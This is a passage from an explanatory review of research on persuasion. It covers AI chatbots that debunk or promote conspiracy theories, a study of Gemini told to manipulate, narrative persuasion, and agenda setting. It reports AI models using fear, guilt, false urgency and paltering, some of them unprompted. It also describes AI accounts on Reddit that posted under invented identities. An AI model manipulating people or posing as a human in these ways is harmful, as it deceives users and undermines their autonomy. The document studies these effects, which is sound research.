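Truth had a clearer advantage in what people would tell others. In the experiment with the four models, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

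Conversations that promoted a theory had a much smaller effect than those that debunked one. The proportion of people willing to share a supportive post rose by 8.8 percentage points after they talked to Claude, 8.5 after Grok and 4 after Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically distinguishable from zero. Even when the researchers counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking changed people's posts about three times as much as promotion did.

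Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. They argue that debunking could therefore keep its advantage even if chatbots on both sides competed for the public. This seems too hopeful, because the posts in their study were hypothetical and people can vote on a belief they would be embarrassed to post. A campaign can also have a language model write the posts instead of its converts.

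### How often a model manipulates, and how often it works

The conspiracy experiments compared arguments for and against the same theories. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, introduced in the first section, examined the methods a model used. It compared one-sided information cards with Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a hidden goal and told either to manipulate or not to deceive.

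Every session ended with a decision about money. People who discussed a public policy, such as police use of facial recognition, could donate part of their bonus (3 dollars in the US) to a group that shared their final view. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small extra bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial of one. The groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants had reason to think their own money was at stake.

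The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Outcome | Information cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
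| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed far more minds about finance than the cards did, and finance was the only area where it clearly affected what people did with their money. The increase in policy donations could be due to chance, although the model raised the proportion of people who agreed to sign a petition from 34 per cent to about 40 per cent.

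The finance and health results may differ for reasons other than how easy people are to manipulate on each topic. The health cards were written as reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, so the model had less room to improve on them. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because its safeguards made it cautious. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversations about finance may have helped people understand the details better than the cards did, in which case learning would explain part of the effect there, which was the largest in the study.

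To measure manipulation, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics. These included appealing to fear or guilt, blaming an outside group, creating false urgency, and casting doubt on the people and institutions someone relies on for information. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of the tested model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it didn't.

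The 8.8 per cent matters because nobody had asked for those tactics. In simulated conversations, where a second AI played the participant, the model used the tactics in 1.9 per cent of responses when its only job was to help the participant decide, but in 22.3 per cent when it had a side to argue and no instruction to manipulate. A persuasive goal was apparently enough to bring out some manipulation.

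The exact percentages are uncertain, however. The AI judge was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones. Experts and lay raters also disagreed with each other about the difficult cases. The contrast between 30.3 and 8.8 is more reliable than either number alone because the same judge scored both versions.

Akbulut and colleagues use *propensity* for how often a model tries to manipulate people and *efficacy* for how well it succeeds in changing what they believe or do. One reason to separate the two is that an attempt at manipulation causes process harm even if it fails, while outcome harm follows only if it succeeds. Separating them also lets researchers test whether manipulative tactics reliably predict success. If they did, developers could judge the danger of a new model by reading its conversations, without recruiting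 thousands of people.

Manipulative tactics did not reliably predict persuasion. In the policy studies, the model told to manipulate used them more than three times as often but wasn't detectably more successful. Some tactics may have backfired. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those in which it blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources tended to change more. These are only correlations, and the model may have resorted to fear when someone was already resisting it.

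Still, telling the model to manipulate sometimes made it more persuasive. The study compared the two versions of the model 12 times across the three subjects. Nine comparisons showed no clear difference, but the other three, one in finance and two in health, favoured the model told to manipulate. In health, it persuaded 55 per cent of its opponents to change sides, against 41 per cent for the other version. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so the study can't show which tactics, if any, made the difference.

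Participants in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. For example, they were more willing to commit money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them became more convinced of their original view. But these comparisons combined people who had talked to the model with people who had only read the cards, so participants in India may have been more willing to donate or buy in general, rather than more susceptible to AI. The policies discussed also differed between countries. The safest conclusion is that testing in the UK can't replace testing in India.

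Developers therefore need to measure both propensity and efficacy in the settings where people will use the model. If they only review transcripts, they could approve a model that rarely uses crude tactics but is very persuasive. Testing only persuasion could miss the difference between GPT-5.2 and its rivals, which was that GPT-5.2 usually wouldn't argue for conspiracies, even though it was quite able to change people's minds about them.

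### When every claim is true

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate did not fully stop it from promoting conspiracies. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of its pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points with the standard model and by 5.1 points with the model told to be truthful. They attribute this to *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, someone can describe real inconsistencies in the evidence about an assassination and leave out the ordinary explanations for them.

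Whether this should count as misleading is hard to settle, because everyone who argues a case selects which facts to present. If selection alone were deceptive, almost every election leaflet would be deceptive. A defence lawyer also leaves out whatever helps the prosecution, but the jury knows her role and will hear from the other side.

A better test is whether the person would give up the belief on learning what the persuader left out. Suppose the dam campaign's model gives a resident forty true statements about cracks, leaks and old concrete, but omits the engineers' conclusion that the dam is safe for another thirty years. If that conclusion would have changed her mind, the model has misled her, even though every statement was true. If she would want a new dam anyway, the omission did her little harm. The number of statements makes the problem worse if she assumes they cover all the evidence,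 as she might reasonably do when the model presents itself as a neutral assistant. That assumption would be less reasonable if the model had told her it worked for the campaign.

The test is easiest to apply to conspiracy theories, where the complete record usually supports one conclusion. In policy disputes, the two sides often disagree about which omitted facts matter, so applying the test requires a political judgement. The automated checks in these experiments avoid that judgement by scoring one claim at a time, so they can't detect a false impression built entirely from true claims.

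## How do stories change what people believe and do?

A story can mislead people even when every event in it happened. Suppose the dam campaign's model tells residents about a real family who lost their home when a dam burst in another country. Residents may then overestimate the danger from their own dam, although they have learned nothing about its condition. People used stories this way long before language models existed, so most of the research is about human storytellers.

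### Absorption, identification and resistance

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that stories persuade people by absorbing them, and called this absorption *transportation*. A transported reader's attention, feelings and mental images all centre on the story's events. Researchers measure transportation with a questionnaire, asking readers, for example, whether they could picture the scenes and wanted to know how the story would end. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) cites Green and Brock's work for the finding that transportation sustains beliefs that match a story even when readers know it is fiction.

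In identification, the reader takes on one character's point of view and goals, and for a while experiences events as that character would. A resident who identifies with the mother in the dam story has imagined ignoring a warning about cracks, so she doesn't need to be told to take such warnings seriously.

Transportation and identification may both work by reducing counterarguing, or thinking up objections to a message while taking it in. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner argued that people can't easily follow a story and argue with it at the same time. Someone reading an engineer's leaflet may object that the engineer wants the contract, but a reader who keeps stopping to object to a story will lose track of the plot. Emily Moyer-Gusé added that stories can overcome other kinds of resistance. People resent pressure, and a story's persuasive purpose is usually less obvious than a leaflet's.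 They also tend to think that disasters happen to others, which is harder to believe after imagining one happening to someone like themselves.

These explanations are plausible but hard to test separately. A gripping story usually has a sympathetic main character and gives readers little reason to object, so the three effects tend to occur together. A high score on the transportation questionnaire may also result partly from agreement, because people probably find it easier to lose themselves in a story whose message they already accept.

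### When facts do better on their own

Krause and Rucker's *Strategic Storytelling* found, across three experiments, that combining facts with a story can make them more or less persuasive, depending on how strong the facts are. A reader who is absorbed in a story thinks less about the facts in it, so weak facts get less scrutiny but strong facts have less effect. A campaign with an alarming inspection report would therefore do better to publish the report by itself, while a campaign with only a few old complaints would benefit from a story.

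Putting strong facts in a story doesn't always make them less persuasive. In *Fact versus Fiction*, Krause-Galoni and Rucker studied advertisements that mixed facts with stories. When the arguments appeared together at one point in the story, people thought about them more and were no less absorbed. This made the advertisement more persuasive if the arguments were strong.

Evidence from ordinary online arguments is more favourable to stories. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) analysed 963,253 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Someone whose opinion changes gives the successful comment a mark called a delta. The researchers trained software on 620 hand-labelled posts and comments, then used it to score how story-like each comment was. A one-standard-deviation increase in that score was associated with 57 per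 cent higher odds of a delta, after allowing for the comment's length and differences between writers. Only about one comment in 90 earned a delta, so most story-like comments still failed.

The feature most closely linked to success was curiosity, meaning that the comment left readers wondering about missing details of a past event. Clear characters and an orderly sequence of events mattered very little, though many people would consider them the core of a story.

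But nobody randomly assigned these writers to tell stories. People may tell more stories about personal subjects, and opinions on those subjects may also change more easily. Two earlier studies of the forum also found weaker effects. So the result doesn't outweigh the UK experiment, in which language models persuaded people less when told to use stories than when told to use facts. A story may well persuade people more than a typical forum comment but less than a chatbot's long list of evidence.

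### What remains a day later

Measuring beliefs straight after a message may overstate the lasting effect of facts, because people haven't had time to forget them. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, therefore measured beliefs twice, a day apart. Participants estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. For one product they saw a statistic, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they saw a single review with a story of six or seven sentences, such as one about a customer whose sushi fell apart and whose waiter was rude. They could win $30 for accurate estimates, and they knew they would need the information again the next day.

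At first, the statistics moved beliefs slightly more than the stories did, by 20.6 points compared with 18.3. A day later, the effect of the statistics had fallen by 73 per cent, to 5.6 points, and that of the stories by about a third, to 12.3. Graeber and colleagues also asked people what they remembered. After seeing a story, 61 per cent could correctly recall what kind of information they had received and whether it was positive or negative, compared with 27 per cent after seeing a statistic. Only 7 per cent of those who saw a statistic remembered the actual numbers.

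People's first reactions were close to what the evidence justified, so the distortion came from forgetting. Thirteen reviews are better evidence than one customer's account of a bad evening, but by the next day the account had more than twice as much influence as the reviews.

Graeber and colleagues think statistics fade from memory faster than stories because people mix up similar memories, and one statistic is much like another. The gap in how quickly they faded grew when participants had to keep track of more products, and stories faded faster when the researchers made them more alike. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they saw a statistic made its effect last longer, although it didn't change their initial reaction. Someone with honest numbers can therefore make them easier to remember by giving people something to picture.

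The experiment lasted one day and involved products people had no reason to care about, so it doesn't show that stories would have outlasted facts in the chatbot experiments, where part of the effect remained after a month.

Stories can also keep influencing people after a correction. Musolff and colleagues asked 1,500 participants to judge imaginary companies. Participants saw an analyst's positive or negative verdict on each company, sometimes with a short story supporting it. They then learned whether the analyst had been describing that company or a different one. If it was a different one, the verdict should have had no effect. But a verdict alone still moved beliefs by about 1 point, and a verdict with a story moved them by 4.2 points.

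The extra effect persisted even when participants knew from the start that the information was irrelevant. It disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone, which suggests that people had kept a favourable or unfavourable impression of the company. Their speech also supported this. When they described a company aloud, their emotional tone matched the discredited story about twice as strongly as a discredited verdict given without a story.

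Most of the extra effect came from people who knew the story had influenced them but couldn't fully correct for it. About a third came from people who said it hadn't influenced them.

An effect of 4.2 points is small, but the point-by-point rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments left no effect on average. Participants in this study learned only that the story was about another company. Telling people to disregard a story may not be enough to correct it.

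### True patterns and false causes

The stories about Justin and the imaginary companies gave people new information, but other stories explain information that people already have. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) represents such a story as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, trade policy affects imports from China, and imports affect factory jobs. This story suggests that tariffs save jobs, since imports may really be lower when tariffs are high, and jobs may really be scarcer when imports are high. But if imports and jobs move in opposite directions because of new technology, the story is wrong about the causes even though the patterns are real, and tariffs may do nothing for employment.

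Charles and Kendall (2025) tested this idea in *Causal Narratives* with an abstract puzzle, so that participants' political views couldn't affect the result. Participants studied a table of past results and decided how often to choose blue rather than green. They earned more when the outcome was "on", which happened half the time for each colour in the table. The table also contained a symbol that appeared only when the choice was blue and the outcome was on. One story accurately described this pattern and ended with advice to choose blue more often.

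Suppose someone concludes that blue causes the symbol and the symbol turns the outcome on. In the table, blue comes with the symbol half the time. The outcome is always on when the symbol appears, and on in one-third of the cases when it doesn't. The person calculates the chance that the outcome is on with blue as ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. Green never comes with the symbol, so its chance seems to be ⅓. Blue seems twice as likely as green to turn the outcome on, although the choice makes no difference.

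The mistake is to use the same one-third for both colours. When the symbol is absent, the outcome is on half the time with green and never with blue.

The story moved people's choices towards blue, as the model predicted. Another story, which also described a real pattern in the table, moved them towards green. The researchers also tried a table in which blue was worse, with a success rate of one-third compared with two-thirds for green. Many participants still favoured blue after hearing a story like the first.

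Many people made such mistakes before they heard any story, choosing as if they had found a false cause. When the researchers asked participants to write advice for others, about half of the advice described causes that weren't there, and some of it led its readers into the same error. A false explanation can therefore spread even if nobody intends to deceive.

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that people faced with competing stories adopt the one that offers the most hope. A single voter has almost no influence on policy, so believing a comforting story does them little harm. But Charles and Kendall found that people who heard two stories pointing in opposite directions usually made choices somewhere in between, and in a follow-up 92 per cent thought that either story might be right. This suggests that a true explanation may weaken a false one without replacing it.

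Causal stories also affect people's beliefs outside puzzles. Andre, Haaland and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 US households during a historic surge in inflation. They found that people's explanations for the surge strongly shaped how much future inflation they expected.

### Why a good fit can mislead

People may also prefer whichever explanation best fits the facts they know. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) base their theory on the assumption that an audience hearing several explanations adopts the one that makes the known facts most probable.

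Suppose a minister launches one large project a year. The first two fail and the next two succeed. If each project had a 0.5 chance of success, the probability of this exact record is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Her press officer claims that she changed after year two, and that her chance of success was 0.1 before then and has been 0.9 since. On his account, the probability of the record is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so his explanation fits more than ten times as well. An audience that believes him will expect her next project to succeed with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, although he hasn't misstated any fact about her record.

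The press officer picked his probabilities by hand, but the same thing can happen when the probabilities are calculated from a record. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's own example, an entrepreneur's first two companies fail and the next three succeed. An investor who knows nothing else, and treats every possible success rate as equally likely, would give the next company a 57 per cent chance of success. If the entrepreneur persuades the investor that the success rate changed after the second company, so that only the last three count, the forecast rises to 80 per cent. This explanation also raises the probability of the whole record from 1.7 to 8.3 per cent, so the investor prefers it even if the success rate never changed.

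The storyteller chose this explanation after seeing the results. If the minister had failed only once before succeeding, the press officer would have said that she changed after the first year. If the successes had come first, her opponents could have said that she had become less capable. Four projects allow six such stories, because the change could come after the first, second or third year and could be for better or worse. Nobody would have known beforehand which of the six to believe. Averaged across all six, the probability of the actual record is only 0.13, about twice its probability under constant luck.

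The prediction also depends on how often ministers change so dramatically. Suppose one in ten does, and the rest succeed half the time throughout. Given this minister's record, the probability that she changed rises from 10 per cent to about 19 per cent, and her next project has a 58 per cent chance of success, far below the 90 per cent that the press officer's story implies.

Even this calculation favours his story too much, because he also chose 0.1 and 0.9 after seeing the results. If he had chosen 0 and 1, his story would have fitted the record perfectly and made her next success certain. The fit would be much stronger evidence if he had told the same story before the first project, which is why researchers register their hypotheses before collecting data. The next project is a better test of his story than the four he used to construct it.

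More evidence doesn't necessarily protect people from false explanations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that a longer record gives persuaders more points at which to claim that everything changed. Persuaders have the most freedom when results are largely random, because the true explanation then fits poorly and a false one can easily fit better. They have much less freedom when an ordinary explanation already fits well. One successful free throw won't convince anyone that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, since ordinary players make free throws too.

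In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested whether people are persuaded by how well a story fits the evidence. An adviser and an investor saw the same ten-year record of an imaginary company, which had changed its chief executive once. The adviser told the investor when the change had happened and how likely each executive was to succeed in a given year. Some advisers earned more if the investor overestimated the current executive, some if the investor underestimated the executive, and others if the investor's estimate was accurate. Investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

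The stories changed investors' beliefs even when investors knew the adviser had no extra information. Investors were also more likely to believe a story when the researchers made it fit the record better. Advisers seemed to expect this, because they exaggerated the current executive's prospects and also adjusted the whole story to match the record. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the process that actually generated the record, they chose the story 49 per cent of the time.

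Barron and Fries then tried to protect investors by revealing the adviser's incentives, nudging them, and giving them private information. None of these measures brought the average investor closer to the truth. However, advisers made less biased claims when they faced a rival story that fitted the record well.

A persuader can also prepare a different story for every possible result. If the minister's next project succeeds, the press officer says that she has changed, and if it fails, he says that her enemies sabotaged it. Her supporters could become more confident in her either way. This is inconsistent, because people who know that any result will make them more confident should already be more confident. Aina shows in *Tailored Stories* that people can form such inconsistent beliefs if they always adopt the story that best fits the latest result.

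Different listeners may also need different stories, because an explanation that fits one person's existing beliefs may seem absurd to another. Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore conclude that persuaders do better when they can speak to each person privately. A chatbot can easily do this, although in the experiments on AI persuasion, tailoring arguments to the individual added very little to their persuasiveness.

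## Do stories told by AI persuade?

The large 2025 *Science* study compared AI storytelling directly with AI argument. For each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. In the basic set, the model had to be as persuasive as possible. In another it had to use facts, and in the storytelling set it had to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives.

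Telling models to use stories worked no better than the basic instruction. It moved people 0.02 points less, with a margin of error of about half a point. Storytelling models therefore still moved people by about 8 points, but that was about 2.3 points less than models told to use facts.

Storytelling models also made far fewer factual claims. In the study's last experiment, which used the newest commercial models, they averaged 6.9 claims per conversation, against 21.8 for models told to use facts. That experiment also had the widest gap in persuasiveness, at 3.6 points. In earlier experiments, the gap was about two points and the difference in claims was about six. At the study's average of 0.3 points per extra claim, six claims would account for 1.8 points, or nearly the whole gap. The researchers estimated that average from the same conversations, so this isn't independent confirmation.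 But it suggests that the stories didn't themselves reduce persuasion and mostly took the place of evidence the model could have given.

It was a hard test for stories, though. A language model has no personal experiences, so it must invent some or borrow someone else's, and the consent form had told participants that they might talk to an AI. Participants also interrupted the story every time they replied, which probably made it harder for them to become absorbed in it. They gave their ratings straight after the conversation, when the facts were still fresh. In the product-review experiment by Graeber and colleagues, statistics were slightly more persuasive at first, but stories were much more persuasive by the next day.

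### Stories about the reader's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories in which the reader is the main character, a kind that only software could produce for thousands of people. Each participant answered questions about their circumstances. One language model then wrote the opening of an event in the participant's life, a second predicted how the event would affect them, and a third turned both into a plot. The participant then wrote the story. Whenever they paused, a fourth model suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

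The first experiment, with 1,007 people recruited online, was about public funding for science. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to the grants that train specialists. A second group read an expert's story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the same software as the first to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. In the second experiment, 894 people either wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives, read a scenario of such an attack from a NATO workshop, or wrote about something unrelated.

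The table shows how much more the group that wrote about the policy supported it than each comparison group did. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 means that the average person in the writing group was more supportive than about 70 per cent of the comparison group.

| Outcome | Science funding: lead over expert's text | Science funding: lead over unrelated writing | Satellites: lead over expert's text | Satellites: lead over unrelated writing |
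|---|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The software made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it clearly changed policy views only on satellites. One likely reason is that fewer people had a settled opinion about satellite security. In the science experiment, support rose among people who said they knew little about science funding and hardly changed among the rest. The researchers also replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive for the second experiment, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

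The expert's story about science seems to have done nothing to raise support. The AI group's lead over people who had read it was slightly larger than its lead over people who had written about celebrities. Outperforming that story is therefore little evidence of how AI compares with a good human storyteller.

It's also unclear how much of the effect came from AI. Unlike readers of the expert's text, the participants who wrote about the policy did some writing, imagined the event in their own lives, and had help from a language model. People may persuade themselves by putting a danger into their own words, regardless of where the suggestions come from. Ashkinaze and colleagues examined 23,496 of the model's suggestions and the participants' responses, and found that the model had supplied most of the concrete detail and the participants most of the emotion. This was partly because the researchers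 had barred the model from attributing thoughts or feelings to the participant.

Their analysis also casts some doubt on transportation as the explanation. The software made people more absorbed only to the extent that it made the risk feel closer, and closeness was more strongly linked to policy views than absorption was. This evidence is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned people to feel close to a risk. But if the analysis is right, personal relevance mattered more than a gripping plot. A manipulator could use this, since the software could presumably make an unlikely danger feel as close as a likely one.

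An experiment on climate change tested the story form more cleanly, because everyone received the same underlying information. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed US parents two versions of 2050, one after little climate action and one after a lot. Some parents read a formal report, while others read AI-written letters describing life in each future. The letters were written as if by either an unnamed future person or the parent's own child, using the child's name, age, gender and location.

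The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies. The parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who donated was 3 percentage points higher after the stranger's letters and 4 points higher after the child's, but either difference could be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect on donations, since the confidence intervals extended up to 9 and 10 points.

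Using the parents' own children made no reliable difference, which fits the tiny effect of personalisation in the chatbot experiments. The letters may even have undercut their own effect by making the better future seem less likely. Parents who feel more for their grandchildren but have less hope of helping them may have no more reason to act.

The analysis included only the 1,654 parents who had read both futures, as Powdthavee and colleagues had planned. Of these, 659 had received the report, 515 the stranger's letters and 480 the child's letters. Apparently more people gave up on the letters than on the report, so the groups were no longer fully random. The parents who finished the letters were probably more interested than those who gave up, which makes it more surprising that their support was no higher than that of the parents who read the report.

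### Trust without agreement

Stories may be better at winning trust than at changing minds. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a US school district whose plan to redraw its school zones was bitterly disputed. Language models turned 2,480 residents' comments into 124 first-person stories, which people then reviewed and edited. Each story combined comments from several residents and attributed them all to a single narrator.

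In a separate controlled experiment, stories consisting mostly of experiences earned their narrators more respect and trust than stories consisting mostly of opinions, but readers' positions on diversity in education stayed the same. Some participants also objected to using AI to write such stories. Residents of the district were more accepting, perhaps because they could see how many comments somebody had to summarise. Seven of the nine researchers worked for the district or had advised it as paid consultants, so the finding about residents warrants some caution.

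The stories linked to the residents' original comments, so readers could check what people had said. Over four months of public use, only 12 per cent of users looked at those sources. If hardly anyone opens such links, a dishonest storyteller can supply misleading ones with little risk, and an honest storyteller gains little from including them.

Trusting an AI is also risky when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online volunteers to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some also saw a short prose explanation of the prediction, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

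The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their own accuracy therefore didn't improve, even though they learned the correct answer after every decision. The more persuasive explanations also seemed to make it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The explanations had no plot or characters, so the experiment didn't test absorption and is closer to the research on causal stories.

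### Invented lives on Reddit

All of these experiments used volunteers, unlike an experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-controlled accounts to post 1,532 comments there without revealing that a machine had written them. After the deception became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed them.

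The Zurich team used three methods. In the first, a language model simply replied to the post. In the second, other models guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could suit them. The third used a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas for changing someone's mind. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a language model compared them in a tournament, and the system published the winner after a random delay. The team also told at least some of the models to ignore the ethical implications of what they wrote.

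Of the comments, 657, or 43 per cent, gave the writer an invented identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history as an immigrant or a survivor. One, for example, was written as if by someone who worked in tech and had met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. Forum members objected especially to false claims of professional expertise and personal trauma. The tournament may have made such claims more common. If drafts with a moving personal history tended to win, readers would have seen many of them even if the models produced them only occasionally.

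Jaidka and Ahmed also counted the ways the comments tried to establish authority. About 65 per cent appealed to the writer's direct experience, and 75 per cent to outside sources such as laws or research. Nearly all the comments disagreed with the poster or corrected them, although most also conceded something. In 44 per cent, the writer used vivid cases as evidence of how common or likely something was, which would be weak reasoning even if the cases were real.

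Another language model assigned all these labels. Two people checked 400 of its decisions about reasoning errors and agreed with about 95 per cent of them. But the researchers had used the same sample to improve the model's instructions, so it may have been less accurate on the rest. The labels also show only whether a comment cited a source, not whether the citation was accurate.

Jaidka and Ahmed say that human comments on the forum usually contain no claim to authority. But they base this on earlier studies of other discussions and haven't yet compared the AI comments with human replies to the same posts, so some of the difference between AI and human comments may come from the choice of topics.

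The Zurich team's draft paper, withdrawn after the outcry, also reported how often the comments succeeded. Public reports gave totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account, and the accounts averaged about 46 comments each. If those totals are typical, the AI's comments earned deltas far more often than the forum's usual rate of about one per 90 comments.

This is weak evidence. All three methods used AI, so any comparison with human writers involves different people replying to different posts, perhaps at different lengths. The released comments aren't labelled by model or method, so outsiders can't recalculate the results for each one. Forum members also pointed out that some of the accounts awarding deltas might have been bots. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind, so people may give one more readily to someone who has just described a trauma.

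Even a reliable success rate wouldn't show that the stories persuaded people, because a typical comment combined personal experience with outside sources and direct disagreement, and none of the methods varied only the stories. The case shows that people in an ordinary online discussion can spend months arguing with invented characters before anyone tells them the characters aren't real.

### Stories, facts and attention

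In experiments so far, AI has persuaded people mainly by giving them facts. Models that told stories in conversation were less persuasive than models that supplied evidence, and the climate letters did no better than a dry report with the same content. The satellite experiment is the best evidence that AI-assisted stories persuade, but no group in it received only the facts, so a chatbot with forty claims about satellite security might have done just as well.

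These studies used stories that took a few minutes to read or write. None tested long serials, video, or characters whom people follow for months. Those forms could work differently, because each new episode would renew an impression before it faded, and people might come to trust a familiar character as they would an acquaintance. Language models make it easy to maintain such a character and have it reply personally to every follower.

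Stories may also have an advantage that experiments with paid participants hide. Few people would choose to spend their evening with a chatbot that lists facts about a dam, but many would watch a drama about a family living below one. If getting attention is the hardest part of persuasion in ordinary life, a story that changes each viewer's mind slightly could have more influence than a better argument that hardly anyone hears. But people won't necessarily keep reading something because it is a story. In the climate experiment, more parents seem to have finished the report than the letters.

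## How can choosing or causing events steer opinion without a lie?

News that a dam has started to leak will reach most of a town, including people who might close a chatbot or give up on a story. So someone who wants to sway the public can publicise or cause events as well as make arguments. The dam campaign could get the local paper to cover one leak and ignore twenty clean inspections. It could press for a public hearing in the week before the vote, organise a candlelit vigil below the dam, or publish a forecast of when the dam will fail. None of this requires a false statement. The evidence on news coverage comes mostly from newspapers and governments, while the work on forecasts is largely mathematical.

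### Which events people hear about, and when

Agenda setting is influence over which issues people think about, not what they think about them. McCombs and Shaw studied it during the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and compared the answers with the content of the news media that served them. A University of Colorado Boulder account describes the correlation as strong.

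A shift in attention can change a decision without changing any belief. Suppose a resident rates the plan for a new dam 8 out of 10 for safety and 3 out of 10 for cost, and will vote for it if her overall rating is above 5. In a week of news about leaks, safety might make up 70 per cent of her overall rating and cost 30 per cent, which gives the plan 6.5. In a week of news about taxes, those weights might be reversed, which gives it 4.5 and changes her vote, even though she still rates its safety and cost the same.

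The Chapel Hill result doesn't show that the news caused people's concerns, because editors also cover what their readers already worry about, and a war would rank high on both lists anyway. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, addressed this problem with a field experiment, a randomised experiment in people's ordinary lives. They recruited 48 mostly small media outlets, groups of which published articles on subjects the researchers had approved and on dates they had chosen at random. The articles increased Twitter discussion of the broad policy area by about 62.7 per cent of a day's normal volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week.

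That percentage compares a week's extra posts with a single day's total. If discussion was otherwise steady, the week's total rose by about 9 per cent, which is still a large effect for a group of mostly small outlets. The increase shows that the articles changed what people talked about, but not whether they changed people's opinions.

Because the researchers picked the dates at random, the experiment is also evidence that whoever decides when to publish true articles can partly decide when the public discusses their subject. The date matters to a campaign because persuasion fades, as it did in the chatbot experiments. A hearing in January would probably influence a June vote much less than one in the final week. The council could also hide a reassuring inspection report by publishing it on the day of a royal wedding.

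Another way to steer opinion is to draw attention away from a subject. The Chinese government has people write social media posts under false names, as if they were ordinary citizens. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that these posts change the subject and praise China, the Communist Party and its revolutionary history. The posts avoid controversial issues and arguments with critics, although many academics, journalists and activists had believed that the writers argued for the government's side. According to a summary by Privacy International, *Chinese government social media programme seeks to distract the public*, the researchers estimated that the government fabricates as many as 448 million posts a year.

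This tactic makes sense because replying to a critic keeps attention on the criticism. But it still involves deception, since a post praising a revolutionary hero may be accurate and still mislead readers about who wrote it. The estimate covers only what the government posted, so it can't show how many readers were distracted.

### Staged events

The historian Daniel Boorstin used the term *pseudo-event* for an event that people arrange mainly to get media coverage. The vigil below the dam would be one. It really takes place, and a reporter can describe the candles and the speeches accurately. Readers may be misled only if they take it as a sign that residents were already frightened, when the campaign invited everyone and bought the candles.

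Some pseudo-events don't mislead people. A press conference is held to be reported, but everyone knows this and can take it into account. The vigil would mislead far fewer readers if the report mentioned who had organised it.

A public trial of a new policy is a staged event, though its organisers may not know how it will turn out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that whoever designs such a test can use it to persuade a perfectly rational audience without hiding any results. Its example is a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report everything to the judge. The same reasoning applies to a public decision.

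Suppose the public gives a flood-warning system a 0.3 chance of working and will back it if that chance reaches 0.5. The system's supporters design the trial. They choose one that a working system always passes and a useless system passes with probability 3/7. This is what would happen, on average, with 100 such systems:

| | Pass the trial | Fail the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 systems that work | 30 | 0 |
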